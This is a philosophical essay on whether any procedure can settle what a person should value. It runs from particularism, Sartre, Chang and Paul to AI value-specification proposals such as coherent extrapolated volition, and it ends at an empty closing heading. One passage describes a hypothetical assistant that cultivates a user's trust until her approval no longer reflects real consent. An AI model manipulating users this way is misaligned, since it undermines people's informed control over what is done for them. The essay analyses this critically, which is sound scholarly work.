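Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000) argue that if right acts had nothing in common, nobody could learn what "right" means. Their paper, *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, illustrates how moral verdicts depend on how an act is described. We hear that someone broke a promise, and we think he acted wrongly. Then we learn that he had to break it to save a life, and we think he acted rightly. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we again think he acted wrongly.

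Peter Tsu's *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2012) sets out their argument from learning. People learn a concept from a limited number of examples and can then apply it correctly to new cases. The best explanation is that they have picked up on something the old and new cases share. So there is a pattern in the cases, even if it is enormously complex and nobody can state it.

Wittgenstein's remarks about games seem to provide a counterexample. Chess and tennis both have opponents, tennis and bouncing a ball off a wall both need a ball, and the wall game and patience each need only one player. Yet no single feature seems to make all four games. Jackson and colleagues would reply that they share something, because each has opponents, or a ball, or a solitary player. This list is too broad, since a lawsuit also has opponents, but a longer and more careful list might work. That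 list could not just name every game, because then it would not explain how people recognize a new one.

Tsu defends particularism with a reply from Jay Garfield, who argues that a pattern people can learn must be short and clear, and that if there were such a pattern in games, somebody would have stated it by now. McDowell had raised a related doubt. It is remarkable that a pupil can go on correctly after a few examples, but it would be even more remarkable if she had to guess a universal formula from them.

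These replies depend on the false assumption that learning a pattern means grasping a formula. Grammar has rules, yet children can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical long before they can state any of them. So the argument from learning makes it hard to believe that people apply moral concepts without any pattern.

Still, the acts people call wrong may follow a different pattern from the acts that are wrong. A complete list of Mara's moral verdicts would not show which were mistakes, just as her choices did not show which of them came from biases. McDowell could also accept that wrong acts have something in common that only people who share a moral outlook can see, much as someone with no sense of humour might not see what a set of jokes has in common.

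### What would rule out a procedure

Someone who says that no rule captures good judgment may mean that there is no short rule, no finite rule or no pattern.

The failure of so many moral codes makes it plausible that there is no short rule for what to value, in which case nobody can memorize a few principles and apply them without further thought. Jackson and colleagues can agree with this. But a systematic procedure could still exist, because a procedure can be as long as we like. A dictionary, for example, gives the spelling of English words even though no short rule covers them all.

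If there is no *finite* rule, no list of principles, however long, gives the right verdict in every possible case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a version of this claim to Richard Holton, who holds that each moral truth has a principle that explains it, but that no finite set of principles explains them all. If the claim is true, no procedure can always derive the right verdict from a description of the case, because such a procedure would itself be a finite rule. A procedure could still work for a limited range of cases, such as choices between two charities.

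Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, in contrast to particularists, think the best explanation of practical wisdom is that wise people have absorbed "a finite and manageable set" of principles that covers all of morality, as *Explaining Moral Knowledge* (2014) reports. This explanation is needed only if wise people can judge reliably in every kind of new situation. If they sometimes fail in very strange cases, they could have learned something much less complete. Particularists have shown that many proposed principles have exceptions, but no number of exceptions proves that a finite set can't cover morality, so the question remains open.

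The claim that there is no pattern would also rule out such a procedure, since any finite rule is a pattern. But this claim is the most vulnerable to the argument from learning, and critics of procedures do not need it, because a pattern may exist without anyone having a procedure for recognizing it. For example, the difference between computer programs that eventually stop and those that run forever is easy to state, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, which it will do.

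Even if there were no finite rule, this would exclude only procedures that replace Mara's judgment. She could still follow a procedure that leaves the judgment to her, such as "work on a poultry farm for a month, then decide". She could also follow "ask someone with practical wisdom", provided that she can tell who has it.

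## Values made by choice and commitment

On one view, some values do not exist until a person commits to them. If Mara works on a poultry farm for a month and then decides whether to put hens or dogs first, she may think she is finding out what matters most. On this view, her decision would itself make the hens, or the dogs, the right thing for her to put first.

### Sartre's student

In *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946), the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who asked him for advice during the German occupation of France. The student wanted to join the Free French Forces in England to avenge his brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940. But he lived with his mother, who had nobody else to console her and would despair if he left. Anything he did for her was sure to help, whereas if he left, he might get stuck in a Spanish camp on the way or spend the war filling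 in forms.

Sartre argued that no doctrine could decide whether his student should stay with his mother or leave to join the Free French. Christian doctrine required the student to love his neighbour and take the harder road, but didn't settle whether his neighbour was his mother or the soldiers, or which road was harder. Kant's ethics required him to treat people as ends and never as means, but staying risked treating the people fighting for him as means, and leaving risked treating his mother that way.

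The student proposed to follow his strongest feeling. Sartre replied that only the student's actions could show how strong a feeling was. The student could say that he loved his mother enough to stay only after he had stayed, so he could not use that love as his reason for staying. An adviser could not make the decision for him either, because anyone who picks a priest from the Resistance over one who collaborates already knows roughly what advice he will get. Sartre told him, "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent."

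Sartre dismissed feelings too quickly, since the student must have learned something about how much he loved his mother from years of living with her. Sartre also concluded that, without God, no values exist before people choose them, but the student's case does not support so broad a conclusion. A doctrine can fail to settle a case that has an answer, as McDowell thinks rules often do.

The philosopher Charles Taylor argued in 1977 that the example counts against Sartre. The student is torn because his mother and his country both have a claim on him, and he chose neither claim. If his choice gave the claims their force, he could escape the dilemma by deciding that one of them no longer counted. Taylor seems right, which leaves choice the smaller role of settling conflicts between things that already matter.

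Sartre denied that such a choice would be a whim. He pointed out that nobody calls a painting irresponsible just because there was no particular picture the painter ought to have painted. He also thought that people who understand that values depend on them can consistently will only freedom, their own and everyone else's. This allowed him to criticize some choices, but it makes freedom a value that nobody invented.

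### Neither better nor equal

Ruth Chang, a philosopher who works on practical reason, gives choice this more limited role. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she accepts that we have reasons before we choose, but argues that they don't always settle what to choose. Suppose you could become a lawyer or a philosopher. Law offers financial security and philosophy offers intellectual excitement, and after long thought you judge that neither career would be better for you. To test whether the two are equally good, Chang imagines that the law firm raises its salary a little.

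1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the philosophical one.
2. The legal career with the pay rise is better than the legal career without it.
3. The legal career with the pay rise is still not better than the philosophical one.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, the pay rise would make the legal one better, as an extra gram tips a balanced scale.
5. So the two original careers are not equally good.

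Ignorance does not explain every case of this kind. You can taste lemon sorbet and apple pie and find neither tastier, then add whipped cream to the pie and still find neither tastier, even though you know everything about how they taste to you.

Chang concludes that one thing can be better than another, worse, equally good, or *on a par* with it. When two things are on a par, the difference between them has a size but does not favour either. For example, a teacher might give a B both to an original but poorly developed essay and to a solid one that repeats the lectures. The essays are similar in overall quality but good in very different ways. Things on a par are still comparable. If a legal career and a career in philosophy are on a par, a much worse version of the legal career would be worse than the one in philosophy.

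The philosopher John Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, replies that such cases show only that "better" is vague. He counts a statement as definitely true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words exact. Suppose philosophy scores 70 points, law scores anywhere from 60 to 80 across the acceptable ways of weighing security against excitement, and the pay rise adds 2 to law's score. Law then loses at 60 even with the rise, and wins at 80 even without it. So it is not definite that law is better, with or without the rise, and our hesitation shows only that. But Chang's first and third premises require the stronger claim that law is *definitely not* better. On every exact scale, law is better than philosophy, worse or equal, so there is no fourth relation.

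Broome supports this with a puzzle about Sartre's student. On Monday the student can stay with his mother or take a fairly safe route to Britain, and he stays. By Tuesday the safe route has closed, and he chooses a more dangerous route over staying. He ends up taking the dangerous route when he could have taken the safe one. If staying was on a par with both routes, he made no mistake on either day. On Broome's view he certainly made a mistake, though there may be no fact about which day he made it. However we make "better" exact, either the safe route was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous route, because otherwise the dangerous route would be at least as good as the safe one.

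In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang accepts that her view permits such losses and counts this in its favour. She thinks people can change direction in life without being irrational, even though they often lose something by doing so. She adds that we can settle a vague matter by stipulation, as when we decide to call a man with thinning hair bald. But if you stipulate that law is the better career, the question of which is better remains open.

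The argument from stipulation is effective against anyone who thinks the difficulty is only about words. The argument about changing direction is less convincing. We can forgive the student for changing his mind about his mother, but someone who kept swapping back and forth, and lost a little each time, would look foolish even if each swap was permissible. On either account, the student's reasons did not definitely favour one option before he chose.

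### Reasons from commitment

*Hard Choices* distinguishes *given* reasons, which come from facts about value or from our desires, neither of which we control, from *will-based* reasons, which come from an act of commitment. When the given reasons for two options, say careers in philosophy and law, are on a par, you can commit to some feature of one of them, such as the intellectual excitement of philosophy. Your commitment makes that feature a reason for you in a new way, and you may now have most reason to become a philosopher. Someone with the same given reasons might commit to security and have most reason to become a lawyer. In an earlier paper, *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* (2009), Chang uses this idea to explain why equally rational people can have most reason to lead very different lives.

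A person can also drift into a career without committing to it, because it is the easiest option or would please her parents. Chang says law schools are full of drifters, but considers drifting rational too.

A promise gives you a reason to keep it because of a general principle, which held before you promised anything, that people should keep their promises. Chang argues in *Commitment, Reasons, and the Will* (2013) that a commitment to someone you love creates a reason by itself, without relying on a prior principle.

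If willing something can make it a reason, it seems that people could create reasons from nothing, and that a cruel man could give himself reasons to torture people. Chang answers that the will can settle a choice only when the given reasons for each option are on a par, and the reasons for torturing someone are not on a par with the reasons for leaving him alone.

Whether that answer works depends on where the given reasons come from. If they come from independent facts about value, they rule out torture for everyone. If they come from desires, the ideally coherent Caligula has given reasons in favour of torture and none against, and he doesn't need to create more through commitment. So Chang's account of commitment needs realism or one of its rivals to supply the given reasons.

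Even between decent options, there is a further difficulty, because Chang says that you can undo a commitment a moment after making it. If Mara could create a reason to favour hens on Monday and cancel it at will on Tuesday, it is hard to see how that reason could hold her to anything. Chang considers the suggestion that supposedly created reasons are ordinary ones that come about in familiar ways, and says that she has answered it elsewhere. But the suggestion explains why the force of a commitment usually grows with time. Once Mara has told the hen charity to expect her money, read about hens and made friends among the volunteers, she has plenty of ordinary reasons to continue, and she gains more as she goes on. The suggestion does not explain how she could have more reason to help hens at the very moment she commits, but it isn't obvious that she does.

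Broome also points out that commitments can conflict. A student who had committed himself to both his mother and France would have to weigh both commitments, and could face the same hard choice again.

### What a person cannot help caring about

*What is it to be a Rational Agent?* (Chang 2021) argues that we control our acts of will but not our desires. It adapts an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which anyone who wants to eat mud simply for the sake of eating it wins a million dollars. You could want to eat the mud for the money, but you could not make yourself want to eat it for its own sake. But if we can commit to something at will and cannot control our desires, a person might commit to something and find that she does not care about it.

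Harry Frankfurt pointed out in "The Importance of What We Care About" (1982) that whatever Sartre's student decided, he might find that he could not go through with it. Deciding to care about something does not ensure that one will care about it. Frankfurt called limits of this kind *volitional necessity*. In a later essay, he imagined a mother who concludes after careful thought that she should give up her child for adoption. When the moment comes, she cannot do it, even though she hasn't changed her mind about the arguments and nobody is stopping her.

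An addict may also be unable to stop doing something, but he might be glad to lose his craving, whereas this mother does not want to become able to give her child away. Frankfurt thought that people need such limits, since someone who could will anything at all would have no settled character to base choices on. He also held that things often become valuable to us because we love them, without our having first noticed value in them. Parents, for example, do not love their children because they have assessed them and found them valuable. On this account, some of a person's values come from her even though she did not choose them.

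Mara could test this by cancelling her standing order and seeing whether she can leave it cancelled. If she restores it within a week, that may be habit, so she should also ask whether she would *like* to be able to stop. If she would not, Frankfurt would say that she has found something she cannot help caring about. That would not show that she is right to care about it so much, since Cohen's Mafioso may also be unable to betray his gang and be glad that he can't.

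### Choosing to become someone else

Some choices also change the person who makes them. L. A. Paul discusses such choices in *Transformative Experience* (2014). The main examples are having a first child and, more fancifully, becoming a vampire. Paul calls an experience *epistemically* transformative if it teaches you what something is like and you could not have learned this otherwise, and *personally* transformative if it changes your values.

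Either kind causes trouble for the standard rule of rational choice, which *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) states as follows. The value of an act A is

V(A) = Σ p(S) × U(AS)

Here p(S) is how likely you think state S is, and U(AS) is the utility you would get from doing A in that state. The rule is to choose an act with the highest value. But if you cannot know what being a parent is like, you seem to have no number to put in for U. Paul suggests that people can choose such things in order to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

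Decision theorists reply that someone who doesn't know an outcome's utility can treat it as one more thing to be unsure about. If parents' reports suggest a 70 percent chance that parenthood would be worth 8 to you and a 30 percent chance that it would be worth −2, its expected utility is 5.6 − 0.6 = 5. Paul objects that a person who chooses this way replaces her own point of view with statistics about strangers. This may be uncomfortable, but it isn't irrational, and people regularly rely on strangers' reports about smaller things.

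The reply does not help when a person's values change, because there is then more than one set of utilities to use. Richard Pettigrew describes this problem in *Choosing for changing selves I*. Someone's present values might favour staying childless, while the values they would have as a parent might favour parenthood. Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group of selves with different values who have to make a decision together. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) develops this into a theory on which we multiply each self's utility for an outcome by a weight, add up the results, and use the total in the standard rule.

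Suppose Mara can spend next year volunteering at a hen sanctuary or at the dog shelter. She knows that a year with hens would make her love them. Each of her selves scores the two years out of 10, and the weights on their scores add up to 1.

| | Past Mara | Present Mara | Future Mara | Total with weights 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | Total with weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year with hens | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0.4 + 2.0 + 2.7 = 5.1 | 0.2 + 0.8 + 6.3 = 7.3 |
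| A year with dogs | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1.6 + 3.5 + 2.1 = 7.2 | 0.8 + 1.4 + 4.9 = 7.1 |

With the first set of weights, she should choose the dogs. If she is less sure how she will feel later, she can work out a total for each possibility. Say there is a one-in-four chance that the year would put her off hens, so that her future self would score it 1. The total in that case would be 2.7, so the expected total for the hens would be 0.75 × 5.1 + 0.25 × 2.7 = 4.5.

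With the second set of weights and no such doubt, Mara should choose the hens. She can't apply the method without weights, though, and it is not clear where she could get them. It would be odd to ignore her past self completely, since she may have given up holidays to support the shelter. But a childhood longing to be an astronaut gives a woman of forty hardly any reason to apply to a space agency. The scores also need a common unit. If loving hens made Mara more excitable about everything, her future self's 9 might mean no more than her present self's 6.

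A more serious problem is that a future self's approval counts however that self came about. If Mara took the pill that would make her care about hens above everything else, her future self would be delighted, so with enough weight on the future, she should take it. The same problem arises for governments that "nudge" people towards certain choices. One test of a nudge is whether the people nudged would approve of it. But Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have objected, as Pettigrew (2022) explains in *Nudging for changing selves*, that when a nudge leads to a personally transformative experience, people may approve of it afterwards only because the experience has changed their values.

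### Learning to value something

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) tries to distinguish such changes from growth. Callard thinks people rarely acquire a major value through one decision. They work toward it, often over years, and this work is a kind of learning.

One of Callard's examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class. She does not yet hear much in classical music, so she cannot be acting on her love of it. But she isn't there only for an easy grade, and would count the class as a failure if a good grade was all she got. She believes that the music has a value she cannot properly grasp yet. Callard calls her reason *proleptic*, meaning that it anticipates a better one. For now, she may need help from motives she already has, such as wanting to please her teacher or wanting the chocolate she has promised herself if she stays awake. As she learns, she relies on these less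 and hears more in the music.

This answers Paul differently from Pettigrew. The student does not need to know the utility of loving music before she starts, because she can take a small step, learn from it, and then decide whether to take another. It also explains what is wrong with the pill, which would give Mara new feelings without any growing understanding of hens.

But a recruit to a cult can go through similar stages. He goes to the first meeting for the company and senses that the others understand something he doesn't. A year later he finds the teachings profound and is grateful to his earlier self. If the music student has learned something and the recruit has not, the difference must be that the music is worth loving and the teachings are not worth believing. Callard's account therefore works best if there is value for the aspirant to discover, which fits realism better than Sartre's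 view. Someone who thinks that commitment creates value can still take Callard's advice to go gradually, but will find it harder to call the result learning.

### The ideal self has to choose too

*On the limits of idealized values* argues that leaving all these choices to a better-informed self, as idealizing subjectivism suggests, only postpones them on some versions of the view.

Suppose the rule is that you should do whatever you would do with full information, and Mara now has full information. To find out what she should do, she needs to know what she would do in exactly her present situation. She would try to do what she should, so she has to consult the rule again. The rule doesn't prevent her from acting, and if she acts, she will have acted rightly. But as long as she only tries to match what her ideal self would do, she never gets started, because she is her ideal self and has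 no one else to copy. Versions of the rule that rely on desires can avoid this, since desires can arise without anyone choosing them.

Carlsmith distinguishes *passive* from *active* ethics, terms adapted from Chang. A person with a passive approach treats every choice as an attempt to match some standard, such as an independent truth or the view of an ideal self. A person with an active approach accepts that some of her choices create the standard. Carlsmith thinks a subjectivist has to make choices of this kind throughout deliberation, not only once the facts are known. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his own ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend was free to reject that self, because what he would become under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it.

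An obvious objection is that creating a standard is just arbitrary picking, like taking one of two identical cans of soup when you have no reason to prefer either and don't care which you get. Carlsmith says creative choices are different because they don't leave us indifferent, but admits to having no complete account of them.

Chang's pay rise separates hard choices from picking more sharply, because a penny off one can would settle which soup to buy, but a small pay rise does not settle which career to follow. Hard choices therefore differ from picking in how the options compare beforehand. They also differ in what follows, since a person may build twenty years of her life around a career, while a choice of soup has no such consequences. But neither difference shows that the choice itself was less arbitrary. Suppose Mara had tossed a coin, committed herself wholeheartedly to the result,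 made friends through it and come to love the animals she worked with. Judged by what followed, she would have done as well as someone who had agonized for a month. If creating a value differs from picking, it must be because she could not have committed wholeheartedly to just anything, and what she could commit to depends on what she already cared about.

### Mara's choice

Mara can test whether she considers the two charities equally good. Suppose the hen charity announces that a donor will add 5 percent to every gift. If she then chooses it, the two may have been equal, or nearly so. If she is still undecided, either the charities are on a par or "better" is vague here, and more figures of this kind are unlikely to help. If she would choose the hen charity only once a donor doubled her gift, she would know roughly how much better one option must become before she has reason to prefer it.

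She could then commit to something about one of the options, such as never abandoning animals that have come to rely on her. On Chang's view, this would give her most reason to fund the shelter, though she could equally have committed to going where the suffering is worst. Judged by the four tests for a procedure, the instruction to commit does well in that it can be stated without the values it is meant to find. Its result can also matter to her, if Frankfurt's limits allow it. But it returns a definite answer only because she supplies one, and it gives her no reason beforehand to commit to one charity over the other, since that reason is supposed to exist only once she has committed.

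Sartre added that not choosing is also a choice. Mara set up her monthly standing order to the shelter before she had heard anything about hens. The payments continue while she thinks it over, and in Chang's terms she is drifting.

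## Choosing a procedure without already having the values

Suppose Mara wants to stop drifting and use some method of reflection to decide. She could think it over at home with the figures, or she could work on a poultry farm first. Suppose she can guess that thinking at home would lead her to favour the dogs and working on the farm would lead her to favour the hens. Choosing a method would then amount to choosing an animal, so she needs some reason to trust a method besides liking its answer.

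A realist can hope, at least in principle, to compare methods by how well they track what is valuable, as with Enoch's watch. But someone who thinks the right method *makes* its result right has nothing to check the result against. Carlsmith doubts that working towards such a result is inquiry in the normal sense, and compares it to making a map with no territory.

### A novel that makes people selfish

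*On the limits of idealized values* describes an imaginary novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. You think of yourself as an altruist, but you learn that it would convert you too. If your ideal self has to know everything, it presumably has to know this book. You might see the book as brainwashing, or as a more attractive picture of life than your own. You can predict that you would take the second view after reading it, but that doesn't tell you whether to read it.

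One imperfect test for separating manipulation from insight is whether the persuasion would have worked for any message. An orator who could have talked Mara into caring most about hens, pigeons or anything else has probably not shown her anything about hens. But the test is too broad, since people grow attached to whichever town they were raised in, and few would give up the attachment on learning that another town would have done as well. It also fails to catch the novel, which converts people because of its particular content.

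Carlsmith also describes a machine that produces bliss. People who spend time in it come to regard that time as the highest good, because their brains respond to it as they do to travel or love, only more strongly. We could say that they are addicted, or that they have discovered how good the experience is. Choosing between those descriptions seems to require a view about how much pleasure matters.

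### Where a standard could come from

Carlsmith considers choosing an idealization without consulting the person's attitudes, based on her actual attitudes, or based on the attitudes she would have after being idealized.

Full information is the best candidate for a standard that ignores a person's attitudes, because someone who knows everything has no reason to put off deciding in case she learns something new. But the standard looks odd when we apply it to other creatures. When deciding whether to have a sick dog put down, nobody asks what the dog would want if it had a mind large enough to know everything. We might say that humans differ because they want to understand more, but that desire is one of the attitudes the standard was supposed to ignore.

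Full information also does not resolve a person's conflicts. If Mara cannot work out what to want for its own sake from some of the facts, she cannot work it out from all of them. She needs further rules, such as how far to prefer a simple principle over a firm judgment. The philosopher Nick Beckstead suggested using the same balance between the two that works in fields with right answers. On this view, if simple theories tend to be true in physics, we should favour simple theories of value. But physicists have reason to prefer simplicity only if it helps them find the truth, and that reason does not apply to a subject with no independent truth to find. Rules that favour calm or empathy raise Enoch's question about why anyone should improve the judge, and they look like value judgments too.

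It would be easy to idealize a robot whose goal was stored separately in its memory, say as the line "make paperclips". We could give the robot any amount of knowledge and check that the line was unchanged. But we would have no need to idealize it, because we could learn its values by reading the line. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such line. If that is right, nobody can check whether an improvement to Mara has preserved her values, because her values were supposed to be whatever the improvement produced.

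We might instead let Mara choose a method by her actual attitudes. Perhaps she trusts first-hand experience and so chooses the farm. This suits the idea that her values should be her own, but she may be as torn about methods as she is about animals. She might trust experience because it is vivid, yet worry that vividness favours whichever animal is in front of her. Telling her to use her preferred method doesn't help if she can't decide which method she prefers, just as a committee that can't agree on a voting rule can't settle the disagreement by voting.

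Even if Mara had a clear favourite method, we would have to explain why her attitudes about methods should overrule all her other attitudes. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. Her second desire is about her first, but that does not obviously give it more authority. This approach also makes attitudes about methods infallible. If Mara learns that her favourite method would end her concern for dogs, she might reasonably count that against the method, but on this view she can't. Some people would also choose methods that kept them ignorant for life. For example, a believer might resolve never to read a critic, and we want to tell him that he would not choose that method if he knew more.

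In saying so, we appeal to his idealized attitudes, which is circular. The right idealization is the one he would choose if he were idealized, but we have not said how he would be idealized. We could avoid the circle by accepting any method that the person would approve of after going through it, but then almost any method would pass, including the pill that makes Mara put hens first and a pill that makes her put dogs first. Such approval is more useful as a negative test, because a method is suspect if the person who goes through it ends up rejecting it. For example, someone might finish a year of solitary reflection convinced that solitary reflection makes people unreasonable.

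Carlsmith also considers mixing actual and idealized attitudes. For example, ten copies of a person might think for a thousand years and take no step that another ten copies would reject after a thousand years of their own. But it is unclear why there should not be a hundred copies, or a billion years. In practice a person can stop when more thought is no longer worth the trouble, but this process is supposed to *define* the right answer, and it would be strange if that answer depended on when someone chose to stop adding copies.

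### Rules for choosing rules

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, finds the same regress in two other proposals. The first is to settle conflicts between values by *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about how to settle such conflicts. Meta-preferences are also values and can conflict, so we either stop at an arbitrary level or never stop. The second is the constructivist proposal to specify a way of reasoning and accept whatever values come out. Korsgaard, Scanlon and Jürgen Habermas, who ties valid norms to free discussion among everyone affected, propose different ways of reasoning, and no facts about how people behave show which is right.

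Spizzirri leaves out the possibility that each further level might matter less than the one before. We can check this with Mara's two theories of value. She gave 0.4 credence to the impartial theory and 0.6 to the loyalty theory, and averaging their scores by credence gave the hens 52 points and the dogs 40. Under a rival rule, My Favourite Theory, she would act on the theory she finds most likely. This is the loyalty theory, which gives the dogs 60 and the hens 20.

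Suppose she has 0.6 credence in averaging and 0.4 in the favourite-theory rule. She needs a rule for choosing between them. If she averages their scores, the dogs get 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 48 and the hens get 0.6 × 52 + 0.4 × 20 = 39.2, so the dogs win. If she follows the rule she finds likeliest, she averages between the theories, and the hens win. Each rule now gives the opposite result from before. The table continues to higher levels and shows how far the dogs lead the hens at each one.

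| What she is choosing between | Dogs' lead if she averages | Dogs' lead if she follows the likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| The two theories of value | −12 | +40 |
| The two rules for handling theories | +8.8 | −12 |
| The same two rules, one level up | +0.5 | +8.8 |
| Another level up | +3.8 | +0.5 |
| After very many levels | +2.9 | +2.9 |

So a regress can settle, as this one does in favour of the dogs, but where it settles depends on the credences she started with. If her credence in averaging had been 0.75, the result would have favoured the hens by 1.6. The calculation also assumes that all levels share a unit and that her credences are the same at every level. Those credences are opinions about how one ought to decide, and she can't derive them from facts about dogs or hens.

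### Writing the procedure down for a machine

Programmers have to settle these choices, though philosophers can leave them open. Telling a chess program to make "good moves" is useless until someone defines winning. Some of the most explicit attempts to write down a procedure for values therefore come from people who wondered what goal to give a very powerful AI. They didn't want to list values because they feared leaving one out. The alternative is to specify a way of finding out what to value, an approach the philosopher Nick Bostrom named *indirect normativity*.

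In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed starting with models of the minds of everyone now alive and the AI's knowledge of the world. In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI finds that Fred hates Steve and made up this reason afterwards, but that he also believes hatred never justifies killing and that his wish to be free of hatred will grow over the years. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of what Fred wants.

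The AI would extrapolate what everyone would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed together. It would then look for agreement, taking three quantities into account.

- *Spread* is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are.
- *Muddle* is how far they contradict themselves.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain them to the person today.

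A strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of humanity could counter a weak, muddled wish held by 60 percent. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky gave the example of an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thought this would be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not to fill people's lives with cheesecakes.

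The extrapolated people decide almost everything else, including whether to keep the procedure. Yudkowsky called it an *initial dynamic*, whose main task is to work out what people would want in its place. This was supposed to let humanity correct the programmers' mistakes, but a group that has to compromise on everything can hardly remove the rule requiring compromise. Yudkowsky moved the rules about agreement out of the essential design before finishing the essay.

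Still, the procedure has to start somewhere, and Yudkowsky admitted that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final procedures, "each of them optimal under their own criterion", which is self-approval again. Yudkowsky was content with any of them as long as the world was a nice place to live, but that relies on a standard of niceness from outside the procedure. The choice of whom to model also matters. The first round includes only human beings, who may then decide whether to admit chimpanzees. Hens would count only as far as extrapolated humans cared about them. In a later remark quoted in the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky said that where the extrapolation could settle in several places, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not decide for itself. That is prudent but leaves such questions unanswered.

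Yudkowsky also considered a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or veto it. A veto could prevent disasters, but it could also block moral progress. A judge from 1800 would have been horrified by much of the United States of 2000. Interracial marriage, for example, would have disgusted even most abolitionists.

Because the AI has to extrapolate individuals, Sobel's objections to ideal advisors threaten this proposal too. Its defenders answer that it only has to be roughly right, because it is meant to find out what people value, not to define value. They suggest extrapolating several versions of the same person, from different ages and along different paths, and having them bargain and vote as a parliament. No version has to live every life and forget each one before the next, so the objections about amnesia no longer apply, and the versions can vote on their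 disagreements.

Other objections to the parliament remain. No member knows every life from the inside. A member used to a far better existence might judge the actual person better off dead, as someone might misjudge life after a brain injury by comparing it with life before. And if most of the possible paths would drive the person mad, most members picked at random would be mad. Someone therefore has to choose the members and the voting rule, which again requires selecting an idealization.

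### One mind for several centuries

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, proposed a procedure that needs only one person. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarizes it, we make a mathematical model of a human brain and specify an environment in which it will spend centuries thinking about what is good. We then define the AI's utility function as whatever that brain comes up with. Nobody has to run the simulation. We can define a number as "how many primes there are below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰" without counting them, and mathematicians can estimate it. The hope is that an AI could similarly estimate what the simulated person would conclude.

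This leaves all of ethics to the simulated person, including whether moral realism is true, so the designers do not have to take a position on metaethics. Christiano claimed only that it was the first precise goal to clear a "not terrible" bar, and did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

The definition is precise but not neutral, because its designers still choose the brain, the environment and the length of time. Putting a dog in the simulated room, for example, might change the answer. A person who thinks for centuries in such a place would also be very unlike anyone alive, and might reach conclusions that the original person would reject. Christiano later gave this as one reason for revising the proposal. A more basic reason was that an AI might be capable enough to gain power but still unable to reason about such an abstract definition.

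In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano was not convinced that people must work out the principles of rational choice themselves, since they might be able to delegate that to an AI, as they might with values. But the AI would need some way of weighing reasons to begin with, so here too someone has to choose a starting point.

### Adding up small preferences

Stuart Armstrong's 2019 research agenda relies much less on imaginary people. Armstrong had proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot reveal someone's values, so the agenda uses what goes on in a person's head, together with explicit assumptions. Its inputs are *partial preferences*. A person has one when she mentally compares two situations that differ in a few respects and one seems better to her. When Mara pictures a dog shut out on a cold night and thinks how awful that would be, she has a partial preference for letting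 it in.

The procedure would collect many of these, some by asking brief hypothetical questions, then put them on a common scale, weight them, and combine them into a utility function. Preferences about preferences could change the weights. Armstrong wanted the result to be adequate rather than perfect, and was wary of long chains of reflection that might carry a person far from where she began. Mara would therefore never have to defer to a being like Galaxy Joe.

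In exchange, the designer has to decide much more. Suppose Mara also pictures telling her friends that she has dropped the shelter, and winces, but would rather not be moved by embarrassment. The designer has to decide how much, if at all, that wish should reduce the weight given to her embarrassment. As with the scale of the loyalty theory's numbers, a modest change in this weight could reverse Mara's choice. Armstrong's method makes such decisions easier to see and criticize than a simulated person's centuries of thought would, but it doesn't provide a way to make them.

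### The specification trap

Spizzirri argues that any fixed specification of values for an AI will run into three difficulties: facts about what people do cannot settle what they ought to value, values conflict without a common measure, and a widely used AI changes the world its specification was written for. Spizzirri calls the combination the *specification trap*, because remedies for one difficulty interfere with remedies for another. For instance, a designer can respect conflicting values by giving the AI several objectives instead of one, but this helps less if the meaning of those objectives changes.

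Consent is an example of how that could happen. Designers teach an assistant to get the user's approval before doing anything important. The assistant becomes part of the user's daily life and wins her trust, partly because trusting users are easier to help. She now approves things she would once have refused. The assistant still has her approval, but perhaps not her consent in the sense that mattered, and the designers never had to distinguish the two.

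According to Spizzirri, a specification becomes a trap when it stops changing in response to what it governs. Regular updates are not enough, because the AI still pursues a fixed target between them. Spizzirri recommends that values, and the concepts people use to express them, keep developing through interaction, but leaves open whether anyone can build such a system.

The example of consent is a good reason not to freeze a list of values, but it counts less against Yudkowsky's proposal, which can rewrite itself. Openness does not solve the selection problem either, because a system open to every influence would be open to the egoist novel, the pill and the ingratiating assistant. It needs some way to tell which changes are improvements, which the procedure was supposed to provide.

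Dai's 2025 warning against inventing one's own metaethics resembles programmers' advice that amateurs not invent their own ciphers, because a weak cipher usually looks strong to its inventor. Dai asks designers to explain how their schemes would fare under rival metaethical views, and Yudkowsky's essay partly does so. If some moral argument would persuade any open-minded human, extrapolated people would find it, and the AI would act on it. That covers a realism on which moral truths persuade people, but not one on which they leave people unmoved, nor the possibility that people who reflect at length end up with widely different views.

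### Doing without a perfect procedure

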